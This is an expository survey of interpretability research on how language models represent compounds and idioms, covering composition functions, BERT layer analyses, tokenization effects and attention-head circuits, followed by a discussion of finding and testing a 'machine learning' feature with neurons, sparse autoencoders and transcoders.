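A model could get part of the meaning of "black hole" from its two words, since a black hole is black and, loosely, a hole. Linguists call a compound transparent if its meaning follows from its parts, as in "music festival", and opaque if it doesn't, as in "ivory tower", which usually means a place where academics live cut off from practical life. A model seems to need a separate representation much more for an opaque compound than for a transparent one. In the evidence so far, opaque compounds have vectors somewhat further from those of their words than transparent compounds do, but transparency explains only a modest part of the variation. Most of this work uses models that don't generate text, and it measures correlations rather than causes.

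### Why opaque compounds need storage

A language model can work out the meaning of "music festival" from its parts by a general rule for combining nouns, though it may store such a common compound anyway. The same rule can't connect "ivory tower" with academics, because nothing about ivory, towers or the way nouns combine suggests them. The model must have learned that connection from texts containing this particular pair, and its weights must store it, whether in one neuron or in several that other phrases share.

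Researchers measure a compound's transparency by asking people to rate it. *A Psycholinguistic Analysis of BERT's Representations of Compounds* (Buijtelaar and Pezzelle, 2023) uses English compounds written as one word, which 189 participants rated from 1 (opaque) to 7 (transparent). "Handgun" averages 6.29 and "cheapskate" 2.00. *A Systematic Search for Compound Semantics in Pretrained BERT Architectures* (Miletic and Schulte im Walde, 2023) uses 280 compounds written as separate words. People rated how literal each word is, and how literal the whole compound is, from 0 to 5.

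| Compound | First word | Second word | Whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| guinea pig | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| flea market | 0.38 | 4.71 | 1.52 |
| biological clock | 4.71 | 1.76 | 2.29 |
| health insurance | 4.53 | 4.83 | 4.40 |

Many compounds are only partly opaque. A flea market is a market, so a model could take its general meaning from the second word and store only the rest.

### Adding up the words' vectors

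If a model assembles a compound from its parts, a simple formula might predict the compound's vector from the vectors of its two words. Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025), in *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, tested six such formulas, known as composition functions. They used embedding models from Google, Mistral and OpenAI, which turn a whole text into one vector, and BERT, an older Google model trained to fill in missing words. For each of 8,956 compounds, such as "bookstore" and "hamstring", they obtained a vector u for the first word, v for the second and w for the compound.

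The simplest function is addition, where ŵ is the predicted vector:

ŵ = u + v

Ridge regression instead learns a linear map from examples:

ŵ = Au + Bv + c

Here c is a constant vector, and A and B are weight matrices, which let each entry of the prediction depend on every entry of both words' vectors. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large weights. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the predicted and actual vectors.

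| Function | Prediction | Google | Mistral | OpenAI | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | u + v | 0.852 | 0.854 | 0.609 | 0.891 |
| Weighted addition | αu + βv | 0.854 | 0.856 | 0.609 | 0.891 |
| Dilation | (u·u)v + (λ − 1)(u·v)u | 0.854 | 0.856 | 0.607 | 0.891 |
| Multiplication | uᵢvᵢ for each entry i | −0.038 | −0.042 | 0.001 | −0.610 |
| Ridge regression | Au + Bv + c | 0.922 | 0.914 | 0.767 | 0.932 |
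| Small neural network | learned | 0.865 | 0.854 | 0.673 | 0.932 |

Dilation stretches v along the direction of u by a factor λ. It does no better than plain addition, which has no parameters to learn. Multiplication fails in every case, probably because it loses the signs of the entries. If both words have a negative entry in the same position, the product is positive.

BERT's high scores are misleading, because its vectors for unrelated compounds such as "bookstore" and "seashell" are also very similar. Nagar and colleagues therefore compared each function's similarities with those of 1,000 random pairs of compounds. On their measure of how far the two distributions differ, addition scored 0.82 to 0.83 for the newer models and only 0.29 for BERT. BERT may have done poorly partly because the researchers took its vectors from a special marker at the start of the text. Miletic and Schulte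 im Walde found that this marker gave some of the worst estimates of transparency.

But random pairs are an easy comparison. The vector for "bookstore" would be closer to "book" plus "store" than to "seashell" even if the vector reflected only which words the text contains. "Bookshelf" and "drugstore" would have been harder comparisons, like the near misses in the "social security" experiment. Addition also ignores order, so it predicts the same vector for "houseboat" and "boathouse".

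The researchers then recombined the words into 10,000 new compounds, including "zoodough" and "hemnut". With Mistral's vectors, addition scored 0.862 on these and 0.854 on the real ones. They conclude that composition comes from the models' architecture rather than their training. This doesn't follow, because a trained model can apply to "zoodough" what it has learned from other compounds. Testing their conclusion would require an untrained network with the same architecture. The similar scores are better evidence about how much meaning the models store for each compound. If real compounds had large stored meanings of their own, they should be clearly harder to predict than invented ones, and on average they are not.

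An average can hide compounds whose meanings don't follow from their parts. In the three newer models, compounds that people rated as more transparent tended to be represented closer to the sum of their words. The correlations with two sets of human ratings were between 0.22 and 0.39, so transparency accounts for about 5 to 15% of the variation in closeness. For BERT, the correlations were slightly negative.

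The success of addition also doesn't rule out a feature for the compound. With a cosine of 0.85, about 28% of the vector's squared length (1 − 0.85²) is at right angles to the prediction. For OpenAI's model, the figure is 63%. A direction specific to "hamstring" could easily lie in that part of the vector, which the study didn't examine.

Liu and Neubig (2022), in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, found a similar pattern for longer phrases in four models, including the generative GPT-2. They used 823,000 phrases to train a simpler map, which multiplies each part's vector by a single number, adds the results together, and adds a constant vector. The map predicted the phrases' vectors fairly well, but its accuracy on a phrase mostly did not match people's judgments of whether the phrase's meaning follows from its parts.

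Liu and Neubig matched each idiom with ordinary phrases of the same grammatical form and similar frequency. Many other tests don't control for frequency. In older sets of ratings, people tend to rate frequent word pairs as more transparent, so a model that tracks only frequency can appear to track meaning. Miletic and Schulte im Walde took 90 of their 280 compounds from one of these older sets.

### Transparency in BERT's layers

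BERT is an encoder, so each position attends to the words on both sides. In "flea market", its vector at "flea" can include information from "market", unlike a generative model's. Studies of BERT can therefore show what a transformer represents about compounds, but not where a generative model would combine the words.

Miletic and Schulte im Walde tried 41,496 ways of estimating transparency from BERT, varying the layers, the vectors and how they were combined. They compared the estimates from each with the human ratings using Spearman's ρ, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The best method used only layer 1 and reached 0.706. Combining the last four layers, a common default, never gave more than 0.248.

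Picking the best of so many methods on the same 280 compounds inflates the top score. Layer 1's advantage is more robust, since its average over all the other settings was 0.373, compared with about 0.14 for all methods together.

The best estimates compared the compound's words with the rest of the sentence, which may explain why the estimates peaked early. In layer 1, the vector at "flea" presumably still represents mostly the insect, which fits badly into a sentence about second-hand furniture. Later layers adapt the vector to its context, and the mismatch fades. If so, layer 1 gives the best estimates because BERT hasn't yet combined the words, and its high score isn't evidence that BERT already represents the compound as a unit.

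Buijtelaar and Pezzelle found the opposite pattern for 628 compounds written as one word. They estimated transparency from L and R, the cosine similarities between the compound and its left and right parts:

transparency = 6 × (L + R) / 2 + 1

In the larger of two BERT models, agreement with people's ratings peaked at 0.476 in layer 20 of 24. The estimates were far too high for "muskrat" and "cheapskate", and got worse in later layers. But BERT does register word order. When the researchers reversed compounds, turning "wartime" into "timewar", a related measure of which part dominates the meaning agreed much less with the ratings (0.11, down from 0.39).

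Spelling might explain why one study's results favour early layers and the other's favour late ones. BERT uses different tokens for the "board" in "snowboard" and the separate word "board", so relating the two may take several layers. But the studies also used different compounds and compared different vectors, so the difference in results can't be attributed to spelling alone.

Buijtelaar and Pezzelle also found that compounds with more tokens scored as more transparent on their measure. This could mean that having visible parts makes a compound's vector more similar to those of the separate words. It could also reflect frequency, because tokenizers tend to split rare words. The analysis included a frequency count, but the count was capped at 100 sentences per word and most words came close to that limit, so it could hardly distinguish common compounds from very common ones.

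Frequency also matters in Joshi's *The 'aftermath' of compounds* (2025), which studies the same 628 compounds. People's transparency ratings correlated at 0.73 with separate ratings of how predictable the meaning is, but BERT's estimates correlated with those predictability ratings at only 0.10. BERT's estimates correlated more with the compound's frequency (0.23), which had almost no relation to the human ratings. Joshi concludes that BERT mirrors human judgments better than GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, partly because BERT's scores fall in a range closer to that of human ratings. But that range depends on how one rescales the cosines, so Buijtelaar and Pezzelle's direct comparison, in which GloVe reached only 0.304, supports this conclusion better.

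### What a space changes

"Ice cream" and the German "Eiscreme" have the same meaning and structure, but only the English has a space. If the tokenizer splits "Eiscreme", the word is both a compound and a multi-token word. Comparing such pairs could separate the effect of meaning from that of the space.

| | Transparent | Opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Written apart | health insurance | guinea pig |
| Joined | handgun | muskrat |

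If a model combines the parts of "handgun" and "muskrat" in the same way, but treats the words in "health insurance" and "guinea pig" like any other adjacent words, then the space between the words matters more than whether the compound's meaning follows from its parts. If it treats "guinea pig" like "muskrat", the reverse is true.

Psychologists have used spelling in this way to study how people read compounds. In *Picking buttercups and eating butter cups*, Marelli, Dinu and colleagues (2015) calculated each compound's transparency twice, once from texts that spell it as one word and once from texts that spell it as two. Transparency based on the two-word spelling better predicted how quickly people recognised compounds as words. The researchers infer that readers combine the meanings of the parts, even though they could retrieve an established compound whole.

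The tokenizer may also cut joined compounds in the wrong place. *CompoundPiece* (2023) calls these "hard" compounds and proposes a tokenizer that cuts between the component words. The paper's stated aim is a model that always computes a compound's meaning from its parts. Such a tokenizer keeps compounds out of the vocabulary, but the model would still have to store the meaning of "muskrat" somewhere in its layers, because "musk" and "rat" do not fully determine it.

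The closest test in a transformer comes from *To Split or Not to Split* (Jenkins, Miletić and Schulte im Walde, 2023), which studied 185 German compounds such as "Zitronensaft" (lemon juice). BERT's usual tokenizer cuts this word into "Zit|ronen|sa|ft". The researchers trained one model on nineteenth-century texts with a new tokenizer, and another on the same texts after a program had divided compounds into words, so that "Zitronensaft" became "Zitrone" and "Saft". When they hid a compound, the model trained on divided compounds had every piece among its top guesses 11% of the time, compared with 7% for the other model. The model with divided compounds probably had an easier task, though, because it had fewer and more meaningful pieces to guess.

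With divided compounds, similarity between the compound and its second word matched human ratings best in the first four layers (0.313) and worst in the last four (0.232). In the original German BERT, which used the usual fragments, the match was best in the last four (0.368). This pattern agrees with the English results for separate and joined compounds, and makes it more plausible that tokenization contributes to the difference.

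This evidence is still weak. The original BERT had seen about 24 times as much text, and with 185 compounds, gaps of this size could be due to chance. The measure is also partly circular, because Jenkins and colleagues represented a divided compound by the average of its two words' vectors, which was bound to resemble the second word's vector.

### Compounds in models that generate text

To understand even a transparent compound, a model has to infer how its words are related. For example, a gas lamp uses gas, while a cabin lamp is in a cabin. *How Is a “Kitchen Chair” like a “Farm Horse”?* (Ormerod, Martínez del Rincón and Devereux, 2024) looked for these relations in transformer models, mainly encoders. *Investigating noun-noun compound relation representations in autoregressive large language models* (Kendrick, Ormerod and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to four generative models,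 including GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B.

The study tested whether compounds had more similar vectors when their two words were related in the same way. It used 300 compounds in groups of five. "Gas lamp", for example, was grouped with "battery lamp" (same second word and relation), "cabin lamp" (same second word, different relation), "gas car" and "gas hose". Vector similarity matched the relations most closely at the word after the compound, such as "and", and next most closely at the second noun.

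This might mean that the models finish combining the nouns only after the compound has ended. But the vector at "lamp" also represents the word "lamp" itself, which could mask the relation. The same few words followed every compound in the test, so this problem is smaller there. A weak match appeared even at the first noun. The vector at "gas" is the same in "gas lamp" and "gas hose", so that part of the match must come from the meanings of the first nouns alone.

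To test whether presenting the nouns together helps, Kendrick and colleagues also presented them in separate sentences. Vectors from the whole compound matched the relations better. In a second experiment, they trained a linear probe to predict people's ratings of 18 possible relations for 60 compounds. For GPT-2 and a small DeepSeek model, the probe did better when the nouns appeared together. For Llama and Microsoft's Phi-1, it did about as well when they appeared separately, so the probe's success on these two models is little evidence that the models combined the nouns.

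All of these compounds are written with a space, and no published study seems to have compared joined and separate spellings inside a generative model. *TokSuite* (2025) compares models with different tokenizers on tests that include English compounds, but it measures their answers rather than their activations. Gong and colleagues artificially split words, including "air|port", but did not include a version with a space.

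Researchers could use Busigin and Pinter's early-attention patch to separate the effects of meaning and spelling. They would need compounds that people write both ways, such as "buttercup" and "butter cup", and a tokenizer that splits the joined form between the two words. They would then run the patch on both spellings of transparent and opaque compounds of similar frequency.

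## What do idioms show about phrases whose meaning must be stored?

"That was a piece of cake" usually means that something was easy. The words don't imply this, so a model must have stored the meaning, as with an opaque compound such as "ivory tower". Many idioms can also be read literally. "A piece of cake" can describe a dessert, so a model can't simply discard the meanings of the individual words once it has the stored meaning. For idioms, researchers have not only measured correlations but also run causal experiments on models that generate text.

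These experiments suggest that models retrieve an idiom's stored meaning in their early layers, at about the same depth where they rebuild split words, and that the literal reading remains available. The studies examined vectors and attention heads, but none looked for a neuron or a direction dedicated to one idiom.

### Recalling and translating idioms

*Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms* (Haviv, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models could supply the last word of 814 English idioms from the words before it, such as "make a mountain out of a". GPT-2 Medium completed 44.7% of them. For these idioms, the right word ranked first while its probability was still close to zero, and its probability became high only in the upper layers.

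The researchers also switched off MLP neurons in up to three consecutive layers. When they left on only the ten strongest neurons in each layer, the prediction changed often in early layers and rarely in late ones, though removing nearly all of an early MLP would probably damage many other predictions too. Switching off just the ten strongest had a noticeable effect only in the first layer, so recall doesn't seem to depend on a handful of neurons in any later layer.

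This task tests whether a model has memorized an idiom's wording rather than its meaning. A model can complete "play it by" with "ear" without representing the idea of improvising, and it makes this prediction before the idiom is complete.

Translation tests meaning more directly. *Can Transformer be Too Compositional?* (Dankers, Lucas and Titov, 2022) studied models that translate English into seven European languages. The models translated 76 to 82% of figurative idioms word for word, depending on the language. When they paraphrased an idiom instead, its words attended more to each other and less to the rest of the sentence, which suggests the models treated it more as a unit.

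Dankers and colleagues then removed the directions that distinguish idioms the model would paraphrase from those it would translate word for word. On average, this turned 27 to 40% of an idiom's paraphrases into word-for-word translations. But removing directions that encode word frequency had the same effect on 27 to 34%, and for German and Swedish the two figures were equal. The experiment shows that idiomatic translations are easy to disrupt, but it doesn't isolate a direction for idiomatic meaning.

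Studies from 2025 traced figurative meaning in models that generate text to particular attention heads and to the token after the idiom.

### Following "a piece of cake" through the layers

Gomes (2025), in *Anatomy of an Idiom*, compared three kinds of sentence in Google's Gemma 2-2B:

- the idiom, "That was a piece of cake"
- an altered version, such as "That was a slice of cake"
- the plain meaning, "That was easy"

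The altered version keeps the grammar and nearly the same literal meaning but loses the idiomatic one. At each layer, Gomes compared the last-token vectors of the idiom and the altered versions with that of the plain sentence. By layer 4, the cosine similarity was about 0.6 for the idiom and below about 0.45 for the altered versions. After that, the similarities rose together and the gap did not widen.

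"A piece of cake" is also much more familiar than "a chunk of cake", which could explain part of the gap. Comparing the idiom with an unrelated everyday remark, such as "That was loud", would help rule this out.

Gomes next looked for the connections that produce the gap, using path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one component passes to another. Here the replacement values come from the altered sentence. The damage is

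d = cos(before) − cos(after)

where cos is the similarity to the plain sentence at layer 4 or 5. Working backwards from that layer, Gomes kept each connection whose replacement changed the similarity by more than a small threshold, generally 0.004 to 0.008. The connections that remain form a circuit.

Across eight idioms, the attention that mattered between an idiom's words was mostly in layers 0 to 2, and nearly all of it acted at the last word. The figurative meaning appeared only in layers 3 to 5. Gomes infers that early attention brings the necessary information to the last word, where later steps turn it into the figurative meaning. The MLPs most likely carry out these later steps, but the method tested only connections between tokens, so it can't show what the MLPs did.

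Some idioms may need less storage than others. In "spill the beans", "spill" corresponds to revealing and "beans" to secrets, while no word in "kick the bucket" corresponds to any part of dying. Mi, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Idiomaticity Decomposability Hypothesis*, looked for this difference in BERT-type models. They hid one word of an idiom at a time and measured the change in the sentence's similarity to a version with the plain meaning:

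Δ = |S(full idiom) − S(one word hidden)|

Scores based on these changes correlated only weakly with people's judgments of how much each word contributes to an idiom's meaning. Either the models divide that meaning among the words differently than people do, or the measure captures something else, such as how much the sentence's grammar depends on each word.

### Idiom heads and augmented reception

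Several attention heads recurred across the circuits, and Gomes calls them "Idiom Heads". Head 0 in layer 2 mattered for six of the eight idioms, with a d of 0.09 to 0.20. Three heads in layer 1 mattered for three or four idioms each.

The result was different for "rocket science", the only noun compound in the set. No head had a d above 0.03, even though the two words are adjacent. With a single example, this could easily be due to the chosen replacements, which included "missile science" and "rocket physics". It is still a reason not to assume that results for "kicked the bucket" apply to compounds.

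A head decides where to attend by taking the dot product of a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier one. If head 0 recognised idioms in general, "bucket" should match "missed" or "faced" about as well as it matches "kicked". Gomes compared four idioms of the same form:

| Query from | kicked | hit | missed | faced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bucket | 72 | 50 | 10 | 22 |
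| sack | 14 | 81 | 25 | 44 |
| boat | 18 | 6 | 70 | 8 |
| music | 8 | 40 | 0 | 81 |

Each noun matches its own verb best, so the idioms share an attention head but use different directions within it. Because these directions only match a verb with its noun, they aren't evidence that the model has a feature for each idiom's meaning, such as "die" or "go to sleep".

The matching can also be loose. "Buckets" and "pail" scored 66 on average with "kicked", almost as high as "bucket". Gomes suggests the model can tolerate loose matches because several heads contribute to each idiom.

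The term "Idiom Heads" may be too narrow, since Gomes did not test the heads on names or split words. Head 0 may link many kinds of words that often occur together, like the GPT-2 head that links both pieces of words and parts of names.

The circuits also contain an effect that Gomes calls augmented reception, in which early processing makes an idiom's words more receptive to each other in later attention layers. Because "cake" stays the same when "chunk" replaces "piece", its query in layer 2 can change only if earlier layers have brought in information about the first noun. This change mattered for one of the heads in layer 2. Similarly, replacing "the" in "kicked the bucket" with "a" or "this" changed the queries at "bucket" in two heads that attend strongly to "kicked".

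Gomes proposes that this helps the model use attention efficiently, because in "a slice of cake" it can attend less to "slice" and more to the rest of the text. The circuits show that the queries affect the idiom's meaning, but they don't show how much attention increases. The translation models studied by Dankers and colleagues provide more direct evidence that attention is stronger within idioms.

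### Two readings of "kick the bucket"

Gomes measured only how far a model moves towards the figurative meaning. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (Oh, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured both the figurative and the literal meaning. It studied Llama 3.2-1B, with checks on three other models, and used 245 idioms whose literal meaning people find plausible.

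A typical prompt was "He would kick the bucket because he was so". Words such as "old" and "sick" fit the figurative reading, while "angry" and "mad" fit the literal one. For each idiom, the researchers compiled 20 words of each kind and added up their probabilities:

F = sum of the probabilities of the 20 figurative words

L = sum of the probabilities of the 20 literal words

They then replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer at the idiom's tokens with its average over all the idiom sentences. Doing this to the attention in layer 1 lowered F by 0.30 and raised L by 0.16. Replacing the output of early MLPs had a similar effect, while replacing outputs from about layer 4 onwards had very little. In layer 1, the same intervention did much less damage to plain paraphrases such as "He would die", so these components appear to matter especially for idioms.

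Oh and colleagues also picked out the 20 heads whose removal most consistently favoured the literal reading. They copied the outputs of these heads and of the early MLPs from the idiom sentence into "He would kick the container because he was so". On average, F rose by 0.17 and L fell by 0.29, while copying random components had almost no effect. The changes varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.49 and 0.58, so the effect must have been weak or reversed for many idioms. The random heads were also a poor comparison, because only 4 of the 20 were in layers 0 to 3, compared with 18 of the 20 selected heads. Copying other early heads may therefore have had the same effect.

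To find out how the two readings reach the prediction, the researchers looked at "because", the first token after the idiom. After layer 4, its vector was more similar to the one from the figurative paraphrase than to the one from the literal paraphrase. They then replaced either the vector at "because" or the vectors at the idiom's words with those from a paraphrase. When they replaced the vectors at the idiom's words, they restored the original vector at "because", so that only information read directly from the idiom's words would change.

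| Vectors replaced | Source of the new vectors | Largest change in F | Largest change in L |
|---|---|---|---|
| "because" | figurative paraphrase | +0.17 | −0.09 |
| "because" | literal paraphrase | −0.10 | +0.13 |
| idiom's words | figurative paraphrase | +0.20 | −0.25 |
| idiom's words | literal paraphrase | −0.10 | +0.10 |

Oh and colleagues conclude that the figurative reading passes mainly through "because", while a direct route from the idiom's words favours the literal reading. The table supports the second claim better than the first. On the direct route, removing the literal reading lowered L by 0.25, while removing the figurative reading lowered F by only 0.10. At "because", L fell by 0.09 and F by 0.10, which is consistent with that token carrying both readings about equally.

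### How context affects the choice

Oh and colleagues next put a sentence before the idiom. "His breath rattled after every step" points to the figurative reading of "kick the bucket", and "The vending machine ate his coins" to the literal one. They kept only the cases where the model's predictions shifted in the right direction.

Even with a literal context, disabling the MLP in layer 1 lowered F by 0.33, so the model was still retrieving the figurative meaning. Disabling attention in layers 3 to 7 raised F and lowered L, which indicates that attention in those layers was supporting the literal reading. The model seems to retrieve the stored meaning almost automatically and then use context to correct it, although context also has some influence from the first layer.

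If retrieval is this automatic, models should find literal uses of idioms harder than figurative ones. *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in a multiple-choice test covering 18 languages. In Chinese, Japanese and Russian, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, since superseded, chose the right meaning for 97.0% of figurative uses but only 35.2% of literal ones. Some of the gap may come from the test, because the researchers reused answer options written for dialogues when testing separate sentences. But native speakers scored 94% on a sample from nine languages, so unclear questions can't explain most of it.

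The 2022 translation models had the opposite bias and usually translated figurative idioms literally. The two results don't conflict, because the translation models were much smaller and had to produce a translation rather than choose from four answers. Together, the results show that the balance between stored and literal meaning differs greatly between models and tasks.

### Comparison with split words

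Both circuit studies find that an idiom's figurative meaning depends on early layers. Gomes finds that attention acts first and the meaning appears a few layers later, while Oh and colleagues find that attention and MLPs both matter in layers 0 to 3. As with the disagreement about depth for split words, the different measures could explain this, since only Gomes's measure requires the result to resemble a particular vector.

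| | Split words | Idioms (Gomes) | Idioms (Oh and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama2-7B, 32 layers | Gemma 2-2B, 26 layers | Llama 3.2-1B, 16 layers |
| Main attention between parts | layer 1 | layers 0–2 | layers 0–3 |
| MLP work or appearance of the meaning | mainly layers 1–3 | layers 3–5 | layers 0–3 |
| Measure | similarity to the intact word | similarity to a plain paraphrase | probability of suitable next words |

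*Inside the LLM Word Factory* reports that twelve models rebuild split words in the first 6 to 30% of layers. The idiom processing found in both idiom studies falls within that range, so depth gives no reason to think idioms need a separate stage. The overlap doesn't show that idioms and split words share a stage either, because many other processes happen in early layers.

Layer numbers are also an unreliable basis for comparing models. Bollepally, Muralee and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs differentiate linguistic traits internally?*, trained probes to separate 20 idiomatic sentences from 20 ordinary ones. Accuracy peaked at 97.5% in layers 12 to 16 of Llama 3.2-1B, but at 85% in the input layer of Gemma 3 1B. At the input, no token has received information from any other, so the Gemma probe must have relied on the individual words. In Llama, the peak comes long after the layers that Oh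 and colleagues found necessary for retrieving the meaning, so a probe's accuracy can peak far from the layers where a model does the relevant processing.

A few attention heads do most of the linking between the pieces of a split word, much as a few heads recur across idioms. But *Inside the LLM Word Factory* finds that this linking depends almost entirely on the content these heads copy from the first piece, since swapping queries, keys or attention patterns changed very little. For idioms, the queries matter too, as augmented reception shows. This could be a real difference, but it may also reflect the test setup, because the split words stood alone after a start marker and their last piece had almost nothing else to attend to.

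Augmented reception seems compatible with *From Tokens to Words*, which found that the attention from a split word's last piece to its first falls by up to about 90% after the first two or three layers. Gomes's main examples are in layers 1 and 2, before most of that fall. Tracing split words in Gemma 2-2B with Gomes's method would show whether the model processes them with the same heads as idioms and whether their queries change in the same way.

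### Are two readings a real difference?

A word split into several tokens normally has one correct reading, so a model can discard any others without loss. But "kick the bucket" may turn out to be literal or idiomatic, so keeping both readings is useful.

The competition between readings that Oh and colleagues observed may come from ambiguity rather than from the way models store phrases. Single words can be ambiguous too. "Bank" is one token with two meanings, and a model has to keep both available until the context shows which is meant. If "bank" were split into two tokens, the model would also have to rebuild the word. Some idioms, on the other hand, are not ambiguous in this way. None of the 100 Vietnamese idioms collected by Almheiri and colleagues has a sensible literal reading, whereas Oh and colleagues chose idioms that people can easily take literally.

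It is also unclear where the model stores the literal reading. The vector at "kick" can't depend on the later word "bucket", so it must still represent ordinary kicking or something close to it. Later tokens can attend to that vector directly, just as they can to the vector at the first piece of a split word. Oh and colleagues replaced the vectors at all the idiom's words together, so their results don't show whether the vector at "bucket" contains both readings or whether later tokens recover the literal one from "kick". Replacing the vector at "bucket" alone would help distinguish these possibilities.

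## How can one find a "machine learning" feature and check it?

No published study seems to have taken a "machine learning" feature from a first search to a causal test, though researchers have tools for every step. Finding a candidate is fairly easy, but ruling out other explanations is harder, because a feature's strongest examples or machine-written label can look convincing even when the feature responds mainly to something else.

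*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) proposed a useful standard for checking features. Researchers should be able to describe when a feature is active, and the description should hold on varied text, including examples written to test it. The feature's effects on later layers should fit the same description. A candidate "machine learning" feature therefore has to pass tests of both what activates it and its effects.

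### Searching the neurons

The oldest method is to read the passages where a neuron fires most strongly, as Elhage and colleagues did. Because the phrase is already known, it is quicker to rank neurons by how well they separate "machine learning" from similar phrases, as Gurnee and colleagues did for compounds, and then read the passages where the best few fire most strongly.

Nobody can read passages for every neuron in a large model. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* describes a 2023 attempt to automate the work. GPT-4 wrote an explanation for each of 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. To score an explanation, a model predicted the neuron's activations from the explanation alone, and the researchers compared the predictions with the real activations. The vast majority of explanations scored poorly, and just over 1,000, about one in 300, reached 0.8.

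Either most neurons have no simple meaning, or GPT-4 was bad at finding it. Nick Cammarata, who worked on the project and is now at the interpretability startup Goodfire, argued for the second explanation in an essay of October 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL in 2023, but now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. A preliminary audit of a newer model, Qwen3-32B, found one main meaning for roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation).

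These figures are weaker evidence for a dedicated "machine learning" neuron than they may seem, because a neuron with "one main meaning" can still respond to several things. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes Cammarata's example of a neuron that detected "iy", then grew to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata treats this as one job with offshoots, but nobody could use the neuron to tell whether a text contains "do it yourself". According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely.

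Readers of top passages can also make the opposite mistake. Cammarata found a neuron that fired on "pr", on apparently random strings in web addresses, and on some Bengali text. The mixture looked arbitrary until Cammarata decoded the addresses and found words containing "pr".

A search of single neurons will miss the phrase if the model represents it across several. Bricken and colleagues add that training may favor neurons with several meanings even without superposition. Suppose a model has one on/off neuron and four equally common contexts, each with its own correct next word. If the neuron fires in only one context, the model gets that one right and guesses among three words in the others. Its average loss is (3/4) × ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires in two contexts, the model always guesses between two words, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.7. Because this loss is lower, training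 would tend to make the "machine learning" neuron fire in a second, unrelated context too.

A single neuron can nonetheless be a decent detector even if it also responds to other things. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons partly from their top passages and automatic descriptions, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

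### Training a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder looks for directions instead of neurons. It is a small network that turns an activation vector x into a list of feature activations f, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds x from the list. In Bricken and colleagues' version, the encoder computes

f = ReLU(W_e (x − b_d) + b_e)

and the decoder rebuilds the vector as

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Each row of the matrix W_e is a direction the encoder detects. Subtracting b_d removes a constant offset, and b_e sets a threshold for each feature. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a feature is either absent or present with a positive strength. Each column of W_d is the direction that one feature contributes to the rebuilt vector. If one of these columns stands for "machine learning", its entry in f should be large at the second word of the phrase and zero almost everywhere else.

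Training adjusts the weights to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The squared term measures how far the rebuilt vector is from the original. The sum, called an L1 penalty, grows with the total activation, and λ sets its weight. Every column of W_d must have length 1. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty without changing the rebuilt vector by halving all the activations and doubling all the columns.

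The penalty is necessary because the dictionary has more directions than the space has dimensions, so many different lists can rebuild the same vector. For example, suppose the directions for "machine learning", "social security" and "prime factors" lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, so that they add up to zero. A vector of length 1 along the "machine learning" direction then equals either 1 times that direction or 2 times that direction plus 1 times each of the others. The activations in these two lists add up to 1 and 4, so the penalty is lower for the list with one feature. The encoder can easily compute this list because the vector's dot product with each of the other two directions is −0.5, which ReLU turns into zero.

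The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate feature strengths. If a feature's true strength is 1 and no other feature is active, the loss at activation f is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. A common alternative, the TopK autoencoder, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest activations for each vector.

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. More data made the features seem sharper. Finding a feature for a rare phrase depends on having enough data. If "machine learning" ends at one token in 100,000, 8 billion vectors contain about 80,000 examples of it, but 100 million contain only 1,000.

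To find the feature, a researcher would run the trained encoder on many sentences containing "machine learning" and see which features are active at "learning" but not in similar phrases such as "distance learning". Models seem to combine the parts of split words and idioms in early layers, so those layers are the natural place to look for a phrase detector. A feature for the whole subject might appear only in later layers.

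An autoencoder can miss a phrase that the model does represent. In a small dictionary, a feature for a rare phrase may reduce the error too little for training to keep it. The autoencoder may also divide the phrase among several narrower features, or a more specific feature may activate in place of the phrase's feature in some contexts. Some features also stop activating altogether during training, so Bricken and colleagues periodically reset them.

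It can also find a phrase that the model doesn't represent as a unit. Bricken and colleagues chose a fairly weak method partly because a stronger one might use the activations to recover features that the model itself can't access. They took no position on whether features are real parts of a model or only a convenient description of it.

### Transcoders and decomposed weights

A sparse autoencoder describes what a vector contains but not how the model computed it. A transcoder, the MLP substitute that Shabalin and Piotrowski tested, keeps this kind of encoder and decoder but aims for the MLP's output instead of its input x:

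loss = ‖MLP(x) − (W_d f + b)‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

This is arguably the more useful tool for a compound, because the MLP is where a model can combine "machine" and "learning". A researcher could check whether a candidate feature's encoder row reads both "the previous token was machine" and "the current token is learning". Shabalin and Piotrowski's results suggest that such a feature would be easy to find but might not reflect how the MLP itself works.

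Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, see this as a general weakness of methods that imitate a layer. The imitation has a different mathematical form from the original, which makes it hard to relate to the weights that do the work. They decompose the weights instead, writing each matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

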